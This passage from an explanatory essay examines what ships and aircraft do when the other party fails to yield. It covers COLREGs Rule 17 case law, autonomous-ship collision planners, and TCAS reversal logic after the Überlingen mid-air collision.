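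A ship must also be predictable to have priority. After leaving Long Beach, California, the *Keiyoh Maru* kept changing its speed and heading, cut through a restricted anchorage and collided with a ship that had it on the starboard side. In 1988 a US appeals court ruled that the *Keiyoh Maru* had never been on a steady course and so was not a stand-on vessel. A ship can still be keeping its "course and speed" if it makes changes that the other ship should expect, such as a ferry slowing to enter its berth.

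Priority also does not protect a ship from blame if it creates the danger. The *Auriga* was on a diverging course about two and a half miles from the *Manuel Campos* when it turned 31 degrees onto a converging one. An English judge accepted that the turn made the *Auriga* the stand-on vessel, but put 60 percent of the blame on it, for turning and for doing too little when the *Manuel Campos* failed to give way.

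The rules have a separate category for a ship that can't manoeuvre. Ordinary power-driven vessels must keep out of its way. The ship shows special lights or shapes, so others don't have to infer its condition from its movements, as A would have to with a car whose brakes have failed.

All of this applies only when the ships can see each other. If they can detect each other only by radar, as in fog, neither is the stand-on vessel.

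### Rule 17, stage by stage

Rule 17 governs the stand-on vessel. Healy and Sweeney quote a summary from a seamanship guide by Cockcroft and Lameijer. The summary divides an encounter into four stages and suggests open-sea distances for two of them, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Situation | Stand-on vessel | Give-way vessel | Suggested outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of collision yet | May manoeuvre freely | May manoeuvre freely | None |
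| Risk of collision | Must hold course and speed | Must act early and substantially | 5 to 8 miles |
| The give-way vessel is apparently not acting properly | Must sound a warning and may manoeuvre | Must still keep clear | 2 to 3 miles |
| The give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone | Must do whatever best helps to avoid it | Must still keep clear | Depends on the ships |

Two ships each travelling at 15 knots on courses at right angles approach each other at about 21 knots. At the suggested distances, the give-way vessel has 6 to 17 minutes to act before the stand-on vessel may act. At that point, the ships are 6 to 8 minutes from colliding.

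Rule 17(a)(ii), which permits the stand-on vessel to act early, was new in 1972. Under the older rules, that vessel had to keep its course and speed until the give-way vessel alone could no longer prevent a collision, and then had to act. Moving either before or after that moment broke the rules. Healy and Sweeney call this unworkable, because the stand-on vessel's officers could identify the moment only if they knew how well the other ship could manoeuvre. At night they might see only the other ship's lights. Where American or Liberian law applied, a mistake could make the stand-on vessel liable for half the total damage, however serious the other ship's faults.

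Rule 17(b) still requires the stand-on vessel to act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. That duty can start too late, because its timing depends on what the give-way vessel can do, and the stand-on vessel may be much less agile. In the simulation model in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, a container ship turning at its maximum rate needs about 26 seconds to change course by 45 degrees, while a tanker needs about 100. If the tanker has priority, the container ship may still be able to prevent a collision alone when the tanker no longer can. The tanker therefore needs the permission to act early.

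Rule 17(b) applies when the ships have come too close "from any cause", so the stand-on vessel doesn't have to work out why the other has failed to give way. The failure may be an oversight or, as a later section describes, a deliberate violation by a state vessel.

Three other provisions affect how the stand-on vessel deviates:

- Rule 34(d) requires at least five short, rapid blasts on the whistle from a ship that doesn't understand another's intentions or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. Doubt is a lower standard than "apparent", so the warning can come before the manoeuvre.
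- Rule 17(d) keeps the give-way vessel under its duty throughout. It can't treat the other ship's manoeuvre as a release, and a ship that delays in the hope that the other will move remains at fault.
- Rule 2(b) tells ships to allow for special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, that may make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger.

A deviation must also be easy to see. Under Rule 8, a ship should change course or speed by enough for the other ship to notice, and should avoid a series of small changes. The rule also requires a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation.

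### Why the stand-on vessel should not turn to port

The give-way vessel must still keep clear, so it may begin a late manoeuvre just as the stand-on vessel starts its own. Rule 17(c) reduces this danger by requiring a stand-on vessel that acts early, if circumstances allow, not to turn to port for a vessel on its own port side.

Suppose the stand-on vessel is heading north and the give-way vessel is heading east. They have the same speed and are equally far from the point where their courses will cross. For simplicity, each can turn 90 degrees on the spot.

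| | Give-way vessel continues east | Give-way vessel turns to starboard, heading south |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-on vessel turns to port, heading west** | They pass on opposite courses | They reach a new crossing point together |
| **Stand-on vessel turns to starboard, heading east** | They continue on parallel courses | They move apart |

A turn to port works only if the give-way vessel never complies. If it complies late with the usual turn to starboard, both ships turn towards the same water. If the stand-on vessel turns to starboard instead, it avoids the collision in both cases, so it can act without knowing whether the other ship will give way late or not at all.

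The threshold formula alone would justify such a harmless manoeuvre even when abandonment is very unlikely. But the duty to hold on rules out such early turns so that the give-way vessel can plan around a predictable course.

Rule 17(c) doesn't cover the last-minute action that Rule 17(b) requires. Healy and Sweeney suggest that this is because ships so close together may need an unorthodox manoeuvre, possibly even a turn to port.

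### What "apparent" means

The regulations don't specify how much evidence makes a violation apparent, or at what distance. The main argument for a demanding standard comes from a US appeals court, which said in 1958, under the older rules, that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if a stand-on vessel had to speculate that the other would disobey.

Decisions under the 1972 rules have been less favourable to ships that hold on. Healy and Sweeney discuss these six:

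| Case | Blame placed on the stand-on vessel | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Menelaus* (1980) | None | It had called by radio, whistle and light without an answer |
| *Shaun* (1983) | 50% | The other ship's steady course and speed had given ample warning |
| *Achilleus* (1985) | 30% | Its crew kept a poor lookout and slowed far too late |
| *Stena Freighter* (1986) | 40% | It gave no warning signal and kept a poor lookout |
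| *Tosca* (1988) | 35% | It took no avoiding action |
| *Sanko Diamond* (1988) | 15% | It gave no danger signal and did not act in ample time |

In the *Shaun* case, a fishing vessel with priority hit a barge that a tug was towing. The court found that the tug should have given way, rejecting the argument that its ability to manoeuvre was restricted. But the court held the *Shaun* equally responsible, because it could have called by radio, sounded a warning or turned before a collision became practically inevitable. The judge thought that even a turn to port would have avoided the collision once the *Shaun* had passed abeam of the tug.

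The standard is also objective. In the *Achilleus* case, nobody on the bridge of the stand-on vessel, the *Cinderella*, realised that the other ship was about to cross ahead. The crew put the propeller full astern when the ships were at most half a cable (about 90 metres) apart. The English judge held that the danger should have been apparent long before that. A crew therefore can't excuse inaction by saying they hadn't noticed a violation that a proper lookout would have noticed.

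Healy and Sweeney conclude that "may" in Rule 17(a)(ii) has come close to meaning "should". A stand-on vessel that holds on after the violation is or should be apparent will usually bear some of the blame, even if Rule 17(b) doesn't yet require it to act. Their evidence is limited to decisions up to 1992, most of them from American trial courts. Courts also see only the encounters that end in collisions. A ship that holds on and is hit looks careless, but the record leaves out the many ships that held on and passed safely, and those that turned needlessly without causing harm.

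### The *Stena Freighter* collision

The *Stena Freighter* case shows how little time a stand-on vessel may have. The *Stena Freighter* had priority over the *Seiryu*. Its watch officer marked the *Seiryu*'s successive positions on a radar plotter and concluded that it would pass astern. He then turned to fixing his own ship's position and plotting it on the chart.

About three minutes before the collision, he let the only other person on the bridge, who was both helmsman and lookout, go below to call the next watch. The autopilot was steering. The *Seiryu* did nothing until very shortly before the collision, when it turned to port across the *Stena Freighter*'s bow. The officer looked up from the chart, saw the *Seiryu* dead ahead, and was running to the propeller controls when the ships hit. The *Stena Freighter* nearly cut the *Seiryu* in two. The *Seiryu*'s crew climbed aboard the *Stena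 Freighter*, and their ship sank as soon as the two separated. Nobody was hurt.

The *Seiryu*'s side admitted fault but argued that the *Stena Freighter* could have stopped completely in two or three minutes. If so, the last chance to prevent the collision by stopping came about when the lookout left the bridge, or within the next minute. A warning signal would have had to come earlier to leave time for a reply. The officer might have been able to turn to starboard after it was too late to stop, but only if he had been watching.

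The court put 40 percent of the blame on the *Stena Freighter*, mainly for not sounding its whistle rather than for not making a particular manoeuvre. The officer stopped watching once he had concluded that the *Seiryu* would pass clear, just as Wald's test stops when it reaches its lower threshold, whereas a CUSUM monitor would have kept checking.

### How much evidence a late turn provides

A rough calculation shows why distance alone may not settle whether a violation is apparent. Suppose that 2 percent of give-way vessels never give way. Of the rest, half have turned by the time the ships are 5 miles apart, 80 percent by 3 miles and 95 percent by 2 miles. These figures are invented. A stand-on vessel that has seen no turn should estimate the probability of a violation as follows:

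| Evidence | Probability that the other ship won't give way |
|---|---|
| No turn by 5 miles | 4% |
| No turn by 3 miles | 9% |
| No turn by 2 miles | 29% |
| No turn by 2 miles and no response to five blasts | 58% |

The last row assumes that the signal would make 70 percent of the late but compliant ships respond and none of the others. Without the signal, a ship that has not turned by 2 miles is still more likely to be late than to be ignoring the rule. If the ship does not respond to a signal, the probability that it is ignoring the rule doubles, and if it does respond, the danger may end. This helps explain why courts give the signal so much weight. The *Menelaus*, which had tried three kinds of signal, escaped blame although it held its course until a collision seemed imminent.

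The table also shows a problem with the word "apparent". A probability of 29 percent hardly makes something "apparent" in the ordinary sense, but it is ample reason to turn to starboard when the turn does little harm and a collision could sink a ship. The suggested distances of 2 to 3 miles and the later court decisions both make more sense if "apparent" means that the evidence is strong enough to justify acting, given the stakes.

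### How autonomous ships hold course and then act

The COLREGs were written for human crews and give few numbers, so the designer of an autonomous ship has to supply them. The International Maritime Organization, which is responsible for the regulations, agreed in 2025 on a timetable for a separate code on autonomous ships, voluntary at first and mandatory from 2032.

One approach divides the work between layers of software. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, describe a system with three:

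1. The top layer plans an energy-efficient route around fixed obstacles, usually before the voyage.
2. The middle layer adjusts the route for other ships and follows the crossing rule strictly. If its own ship is the stand-on vessel, it holds course and speed.
3. The bottom layer looks only a short way ahead. It has no instruction to hold on, so it manoeuvres if another ship comes close enough, whoever has priority.

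The ship therefore switches from holding its course to manoeuvring without ever judging whether the other ship intends to comply. The switch depends on how far ahead the bottom layer predicts and how much clearance it is set to keep. In three simulated scenarios, some with ships that ignored the rules, the system avoided every collision. These results show that the layers can work together, but three scenarios are too few to estimate how often they would fail.

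*The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) explains the bottom layer in more detail. This layer compares a limited set of possible manoeuvre sequences, carries out the first manoeuvre of the best one, and then plans again. It favours manoeuvres that follow the rules on head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters, but it can ignore those rules if necessary. When it does, it leaves more room.

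The design responds to a problem in the group's earlier sea trials, where the algorithm kept changing its planned manoeuvre because radar gave noisy estimates of the other ship's course and speed. Another ship's crew would find such changes hard to interpret, and Rule 8 advises against them. The researchers tested the new algorithm with radar in a Norwegian fjord in 2017 and report good performance. The test boat was 8.45 metres long and could reach 18 metres per second, so it could escape from situations that a tanker could not.

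### Predicting compliance and preparing for the worst

A planner has no protection against a violation if it always assumes the other ship will comply, but it could rarely hold its course if it always assumed the worst. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) uses each assumption for a different decision.

In an ordinary encounter, their software predicts that the other ship will follow the rules. If its own ship is the give-way vessel, the software predicts that the other will hold course and speed, and searches for a turn that avoids the predicted path. If its own ship is the stand-on vessel, the software only allows it to hold course and speed.

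The software calculates every position that the other ship could reach within the next three minutes. If any of these overlaps the position its own ship would have at the same time by keeping its course and speed, the software switches to an emergency manoeuvre. The calculation allows for the other ship accelerating in any direction by up to 0.045 metres per second squared. After one minute, the other ship could be about 80 metres from where a constant course would have taken it, and after three, about 730 metres. Looking further ahead would give an earlier warning but trigger many more emergencies over ships that were about to pass safely.

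Krasowski and Althoff used 2,000 artificial encounters to train agents by reinforcement learning, setting aside 30 percent for testing. The other ship kept a nearly constant course and speed. They trained ten agents that could choose only approved actions and ten without that restriction, then compared the two groups.

| Training | Checks during the test | Reached the goal | Collided | Time under emergency control |
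|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for following the rules | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | None |
| Reward for following the rules | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | None |
| Only approved actions allowed | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 6.2% |
| No reward for following the rules | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Reward for following the rules | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 10.0% |

A reward for obeying the rules barely reduced collisions, while the checks eliminated them. Adding the checks only after training also worked, but it roughly halved the proportion of agents that reached their goals, probably because the checks led them into situations they had rarely met in training. In 49 encounters based on recorded traffic off the US coast, the agents trained with the checks again had no collisions, while both kinds of agent without the checks had a collision rate of 0.41 percent.

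The collision rates of 3 to 4 percent mentioned at the start come from the same 2,000 artificial encounters in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*. The simulated ships follow the crossing rule but have no emergency manoeuvre, and in every collision the simulated ship was the stand-on vessel. When the researchers replaced the unresponsive ship with a second rule-following one, there were no collisions in 2,000 encounters. The collisions therefore came from ships that obeyed the duty to hold on but could not apply the rest of Rule 17.

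The researchers made the encounters dangerous on purpose, so these rates don't estimate the risk at sea. Each ship starts 2,000 to 3,500 metres from the point of closest approach. If the courses are at right angles, the ships begin about 1.5 to 2.7 miles apart, roughly the distance at which Cockcroft and Lameijer would already allow the stand-on vessel to act.

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their agent follows the formal version of the rules, but they can't prove that its emergency manoeuvre prevents a collision, because the COLREGs don't define the safest manoeuvre. The agent usually steers behind the other ship's stern. For a stand-on vessel with another ship crossing from port, that generally means turning to port. This works if the other ship carries on, as it always does in the tests. If the other ship turned to starboard late, both ships could turn towards the same water. The software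 keeps updating its target and might recover, but the tests don't show whether it would, because the other ship never complies late in them.

The agent also has no option between keeping its course and speed and making an emergency manoeuvre. It can't sound a warning or turn to starboard early, when a violation becomes apparent. Courts blamed the *Shaun* and the *Stena Freighter* for omitting steps of this kind. An autonomous ship with the same design could be partly to blame for the collisions it had, even if it avoided most.

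The method, like the COLREGs, handles only two ships at a time. If a ship must hold its course for one vessel and turn for another, the rules don't specify which duty comes first. Krasowski and Althoff argue that regulators would have to fill this gap before anyone could prove that a ship complies in heavier traffic.

### Inferring what the other ship intends

A ship could make better use of the time before an emergency if it could estimate whether the other ship intends to comply. Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024), in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance...*, describe earlier work by Cho and colleagues that estimates this intention with a dynamic Bayesian network. Such a network treats the intention as a hidden state that can change and updates its probability with each observation, much as A does at the passage. The ship then does more to avoid a collision when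 the other seems less likely to comply.

Jeong and colleagues see two weaknesses in methods that infer whether another ship is complying with the rules. A ship using these methods must first determine which rule applies, but the border between a head-on and a crossing encounter is vague. It may also wait to act until the other ship has clearly broken the rule.

Their own method instead uses a neural network to predict, from the other ship's recent movements, which side it will pass on. The other ship will pass on the left if the line of sight to it swings anticlockwise, and on the right if the line swings clockwise. If the line hardly moves, the ships are on a collision course, which is the same test that Rule 7 applies to the compass bearing. The researchers trained the network on a month of recorded ship traffic, with artificial examples added, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 combines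 missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best score).

The planner then chooses a course and speed that keep a safe distance, stay reasonably close to the route, and make the passing side clearer. If it is unclear whether a ship will pass to the left or right, the planner favours a turn that swings the line of sight quickly in one direction.

The simulations put 10, 20 or 30 other vessels in a square 200 metres across, and at least 80 percent of them made no attempt to avoid anyone. The boat reached its goal without a collision or near miss in 95.9 percent of runs with the full method, 93.6 percent when the method used only the latest observation, and 92.6 percent when it ignored intentions. If near misses count as successes, every method tested succeeded in more than 97 percent of runs, so the prediction mainly helped the boat keep a greater distance. Traffic in which some vessels tried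 to cooperate was not always safer, perhaps because their manoeuvres conflicted.

Jeong and colleagues also replayed a 2015 collision off Cape Kodomari in Japan. A 225-metre ship failed to give way to a 12.6-metre vessel, whose crew thought it would pass ahead and did too little to avoid it. In the replay, the small vessel predicted the passing side correctly and kept clear. It also kept clear, by a slightly smaller margin, when the researchers replaced its predictions with random ones. The planner's safety distance was enough to prevent this collision, so the replay provides little evidence about the value of inferring intentions.

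The method also conflicts with the rule it is meant to support, because it may turn its own ship early even when that ship is the stand-on vessel. Jeong and colleagues defend this as good seamanship. An early turn is lawful at long range, before there is a risk of collision. After that, Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed until a violation is apparent, and turning early makes it harder for the give-way vessel to plan its own turn. A ship could use the same predictions and avoid this conflict by keeping its course and speed while the other ship is likely to comply, sounding five blasts when it begins to doubt this, and turning to starboard if the other ship does not respond.

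## Aircraft: reversing an agreed manoeuvre when a pilot does not comply

A ship's crew usually has several minutes to judge whether another vessel will give way, but two airliners on a collision course may have less than one minute. Their collision avoidance systems therefore coordinate by radio so that one instructs its pilots to climb and the other instructs its pilots to descend. The equipment is bound by this plan, but pilots can act against it. In 2002, one crew followed its instruction while another did the opposite, and neither system reversed the plan.

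### How two aircraft agree who climbs

International rules require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, on airliners with more than 19 seats. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Each aircraft's system interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their identity and altitude. It then projects both flight paths forward in a straight line. If the paths come too close, it issues a traffic alert, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Above 20,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds before the closest approach for the alert and 35 seconds for the advisory, according to *Investigation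 Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

Suppose A and B are now two aircraft in level flight, 35 seconds from their closest approach, with A 50 feet above B. A's system compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity until A is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. A would move about 710 feet in either direction, so it would pass 760 feet from B by climbing and 660 feet by descending. The system therefore chooses a climb, then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

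B's system makes the same comparison and would normally choose a descent, but small altitude errors could lead both systems to choose the same direction. To prevent this, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend" message, which limits the other system to a compatible manoeuvre. Like the colour of a signal, the address is an arbitrary basis for priority that works because both parties can observe it. Nobody on board gains by going up rather than down, so this is close to a pure coordination game, and a pilot has little reason to exploit the other.

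The danger depends on how a pilot fails to comply. If both pilots follow their advisories, A and B pass about 1,470 feet apart. If B's pilot ignores the advisory and stays level, the aircraft still pass 760 feet apart. But if B climbs along with A, their separation stays at the original 50 feet.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo north and a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers west were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and his direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him. BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders:

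| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Advisory to descend | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot pushes the control column forward to descend |
| 34 | The pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the advisory to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
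| 30 | | The pilot pulls the column back, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 27 | The copilot remarks on the traffic | The pilot pushes the column forward again |
| 22 | Advisory to descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it | |
| 8 | | Advisory to climb faster |
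| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Both systems had worked as designed. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead. Its operations manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, although it also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. The international rules didn't clearly state whether the controller or the advisory had priority. Of the four explanations of an apparent violation, the one that fits best is that the crew was following a different convention, because it knew about the advisory and chose to obey the controller, whom it had reason to trust.

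Russia's published right-of-way rules also favoured a descent by the Tupolev, because the Boeing was on its left. The rules required a pilot who saw another aircraft at the same level to descend if it was on the left and climb if it was on the right. Nothing in the cockpit recording suggests that the crew had this rule in mind, since the captain cited only the controller. But if each crew had relied on the rules it knew best, the Tupolev would have descended under the Russian rule and the Boeing under TCAS.

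Six seconds after the advisory, the Tupolev's pilot pulled the column back, which even a close observer could have mistaken for the start of late compliance. If the Boeing had switched to a climb at that moment and the Tupolev had then obeyed its advisory, both would have climbed.

In a statement appended to the accident report, the Russian authorities argued that the Boeing's crew could have prevented the collision, because they were on the same radio frequency and heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. The radio call was evidence of what the Tupolev would do, but to use it the crew had to connect a call sign with a symbol on the display within seconds, while the copilot was still returning to his seat. The Boeing would then have had to climb towards an aircraft whose own system was still issuing a climb instruction,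 and a change of direction is much safer if both systems make it together.

### Why neither system reversed

Version 7 of TCAS, the standard at the time, could make such a change. In a reversal, the two systems swap directions, so that a crew already descending against its advisory receives an advisory to descend and the other receives one to climb. BFU lists four conditions for a reversal:

- The new directions had to promise more separation at the closest approach than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
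- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the calculated collision.

The designers added these conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the system less. At Überlingen, the two time limits still left 23 seconds in which a reversal was possible, but the requirement for existing separation blocked one when both aircraft needed it. The Boeing had to be more than 100 feet above the Tupolev before it could receive an advisory to climb, and the two aircraft had started about 50 feet apart and were descending together.

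Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar (2006), in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, identify a second weakness. Each system kept its chosen direction as long as it projected that the direction would work, and the projection assumed that the pilot of its own aircraft would follow the advisory. The Tupolev's system could therefore keep predicting a climb that never began. It responded 28 seconds after the first advisory by issuing another to climb faster.

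By 2006, investigators knew of 12 incidents with late or missing reversals, including Überlingen and a near-collision in Japan. Monitoring programmes had brought most of them to light. From two incidents at one European airline over 14 months, Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that events involving two TCAS-equipped aircraft occurred 4.7 times per million flight hours and would lead to one collision in Europe every four years. With so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the event rate is wide, corresponding to anything from about one collision a year to one every 30 years.

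### Letting the violator's equipment report the violation

Under the repair, known as CP112E, each system monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed after an advisory. If the pilot isn't complying, the system bases its projection on the measured vertical speed instead of assuming compliance, which makes a reversal more likely. CP112E also relaxes the requirement that the aircraft be some distance apart vertically, so a reversal is possible when they are descending side by side.

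An earlier version, CP112, existed before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the Überlingen encounter with CP112, TCAS produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft sufficiently if the Boeing's crew had followed it. This simulation didn't test CP112E.

The compliance monitor solves the detection problem by moving it to the aircraft whose pilot isn't complying. At the narrow passage, A has to infer from a distance whether B intends to yield. CP112E works as if B's own car detected that its driver wasn't yielding and arranged the change with A. This is much easier, because the violator's equipment can compare the advisory its pilot received with the aircraft's movement, which it measures directly. It also doesn't need to determine why the pilot isn't complying, since a pilot who misread the display and one who preferred the controller's instruction both produce the wrong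 vertical speed.

But an aircraft can't provide this protection alone. If the other aircraft has no TCAS, or has it switched off, nothing on board that aircraft can detect the violation and coordinate a response. The monitor would also be useless against an operator who tampered with it. The method suits aviation because everyone involved wants to avoid a collision and regulators control the equipment. A designer of delivery robots couldn't assume either about a competitor's machines.

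### What the repair achieved in simulation

Zeitlin and colleagues report several evaluations using the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Lower is better. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Each simulation run drew about a million encounters from a model of traffic in the United States, traffic in Europe, or a blend of the two that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses. In each cell below, the first figure is for version 7 and the second is for CP112E. Where both aircraft have TCAS, both use the same version.

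| Traffic model | Both pilots follow their advisories | One pilot ignores the advisory | The other aircraft has no TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% → 2.3% | 9.7% → 8.1% | — |
| Europe | 2.0% → 2.0% | 23.1% → 20.2% | 23.1% → 22.1% |
| ICAO | 1.0% → 1.0% | 42.2% → 32.0% | 28.6% → 26.2% |

CP112E left the risk almost unchanged when both pilots complied and reduced it when one didn't. The gains were smaller against aircraft without TCAS. This fits the explanation above, because the compliance monitor has no counterpart in those encounters and most of the gain has to come from the relaxed separation requirement.

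In the ICAO model, TCAS version 7 did worse against a TCAS-equipped aircraft whose pilot ignored the advisory than against an aircraft without TCAS. This was probably because the coordination rules kept the complying aircraft in a manoeuvre that depended on the other pilot complying too. An agreement that one party breaks can therefore be more dangerous than no agreement. CP112E removed more than half of version 7's disadvantage against the non-complying aircraft.

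The size of the risk depends heavily on the details of the simulation. A European team, also using an ICAO model with one pilot not responding, found that the repair reduced the risk from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, far below the 42.2 and 32.0 percent in the table. The risk fell in every traffic model, which is better evidence for the repair than any single percentage.

In one set of simulations that concentrated on the kind of encounter in which version 7 fails, CP112E reduced near mid-air collisions by 46 percent overall. The reduction was about 50 percent in the higher altitude layers but only 24 percent in the lowest, where TCAS issues its advisories 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach. If a reversal must come at least nine seconds after the first advisory and at least four seconds before the collision, the window for it is only 2 to 7 seconds, compared with 23 seconds at Überlingen.

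Pilots who respond late are a harder problem. In the same kind of encounter, CP112E reduced near mid-air collisions by only about 10 percent when the pilot responded slowly, taking nine seconds to react and then climbing or descending at no more than 500 feet per minute. Slow responses can also turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one. Compared with encounters in which both pilots responded promptly, near mid-air collisions that TCAS itself caused were about 40 times as frequent when one pilot didn't respond and about 100 times as frequent when both responded slowly.

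The repair also has a drawback, because a system that can reverse will sometimes do so when the original plan would have worked. Zeitlin and colleagues compared the collisions that only CP112E would prevent with those that only version 7 would prevent. If pilots always complied, version 7 would be slightly safer. The two were equally safe at about 99 percent compliance, which is a threshold for the whole fleet. Once more than about one pilot in a hundred ignores advisories, it is safer for the equipment not to rely on compliance. At realistic compliance rates, the risk of keeping version 7 was about seven times the risk of replacing it.

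A crew that always follows its advisories gets little protection from its own aircraft's compliance monitor and depends on the other aircraft's. In the European model, the risk ratio with one upgraded aircraft was 21.7 percent, about halfway between the old and new figures. In the US model it was 9.4 percent, much closer to the old one. An airline with well-trained crews therefore has little incentive of its own to upgrade, which is a reason for regulators to require the change. TCAS version 7.1, which includes it, is now mandatory in Europe.

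### How often pilots comply

Compliance is nowhere near 99 percent. Zeitlin and colleagues report that radar monitoring around Boston found that most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high proportion moved the wrong way. The most detailed recent figures come from Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who analysed a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*. They examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and judged them in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory. Method B also allows for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change direction. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results:

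| | Method A, after 8 seconds | Method A, after 12 seconds | Method B, after 8 seconds | Method B, after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flown at the required vertical speed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The methods differ so much because Method A can misclassify a late response as a violation. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Even this pilot would narrowly fail the test at eight seconds, and a pilot who was climbing when the advisory came would fail by more. Method A's share of opposite responses halves between 8 and 12 seconds, which suggests that many of these pilots were still changing direction. The radar data updates only every four seconds, which adds to the uncertainty.

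Under both methods, just over half of the advisories had produced the required vertical speed after 12 seconds. The methods give different rates of opposite responses, and this difference matters more because such responses can remove nearly all of the separation. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a joint survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA, puts the rate between the two, at 6 percent of responses. It also reports that 15 percent of advisories were not followed. IATA planned to add measures based on Method B to its data service for airlines in 2025.

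These figures are not directly comparable with the 99 percent threshold, because the simulated pilots either responded in the standard way or not at all, while many real pilots respond weakly or late. But even if weak responses count as compliance, the survey's 15 percent non-compliance rate is far above the 1 percent at which CP112E becomes the safer choice.

In the survey, the main reason for not following an advisory, at 45 percent, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft, and such a pilot may believe the advisory is unnecessary. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' association IFALPA warns that an aircraft visible from the cockpit may not be the one on the display. A pilot who confuses the two could steer away from a harmless aircraft and towards the dangerous one. The conflict that confused the Tupolev's crew should now be rarer because the rules are clearer. *Resolution advisories*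 (2025), from the Swiss aviation office, explains that pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller.

The radar data also shows a limit to any repair that depends on the counterpart's equipment. Both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters, or about one in six. In the rest, the counterpart's system had issued no advisory, so it could not detect a violation. On an average day, 122 flights in this airspace operated with TCAS out of service, and about 50 aircraft had it set to issue alerts but not advisories.

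### ACAS X: uncertainty instead of assumed compliance

TCAS uses hand-written rules, and changing one can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Its successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), instead looks up its decisions in a table. The version for airliners uses the same vertical advisories as TCAS. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty. A situation consists of the altitude difference, both vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

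Designers compute the table in advance by working backwards from the closest approach, as A did from its last chance to avoid B. Katz and colleagues explain that the calculation allows for people not behaving as designers expect. It models the other aircraft, called the intruder, as accelerating up or down at random, with no tendency in either direction. It also models the aircraft's own pilot as starting to respond after a random delay, rather than the exact five seconds used in TCAS.

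ACAS X therefore does not distinguish between compliant, mistaken and hostile intruders. It responds to the intruder's measured vertical speed and allows for that speed to change. If the intruder keeps descending, the table rates a descent by its own aircraft as increasingly dangerous, whatever the intruder's reason. This avoids the risk of settling on the wrong type, but it leaves out the evidence that a pilot's delay provides. The random delay follows a geometric distribution, in which the chance of a response in the next second is always the same. A pilot who has ignored an advisory for ten seconds is then as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just received it, whereas an observer who allowed for different types of pilot would think the first pilot less likely to respond.

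The designers also replaced the strict conditions for a reversal with a penalty. As an invented example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 100 for a reversal. The system should then reverse the manoeuvre if doing so lowers the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point. Whether the aircraft are already 100 feet apart matters only if it affects that probability. Alerts also carry a penalty, so the system issues one only when the expected benefit is large enough.

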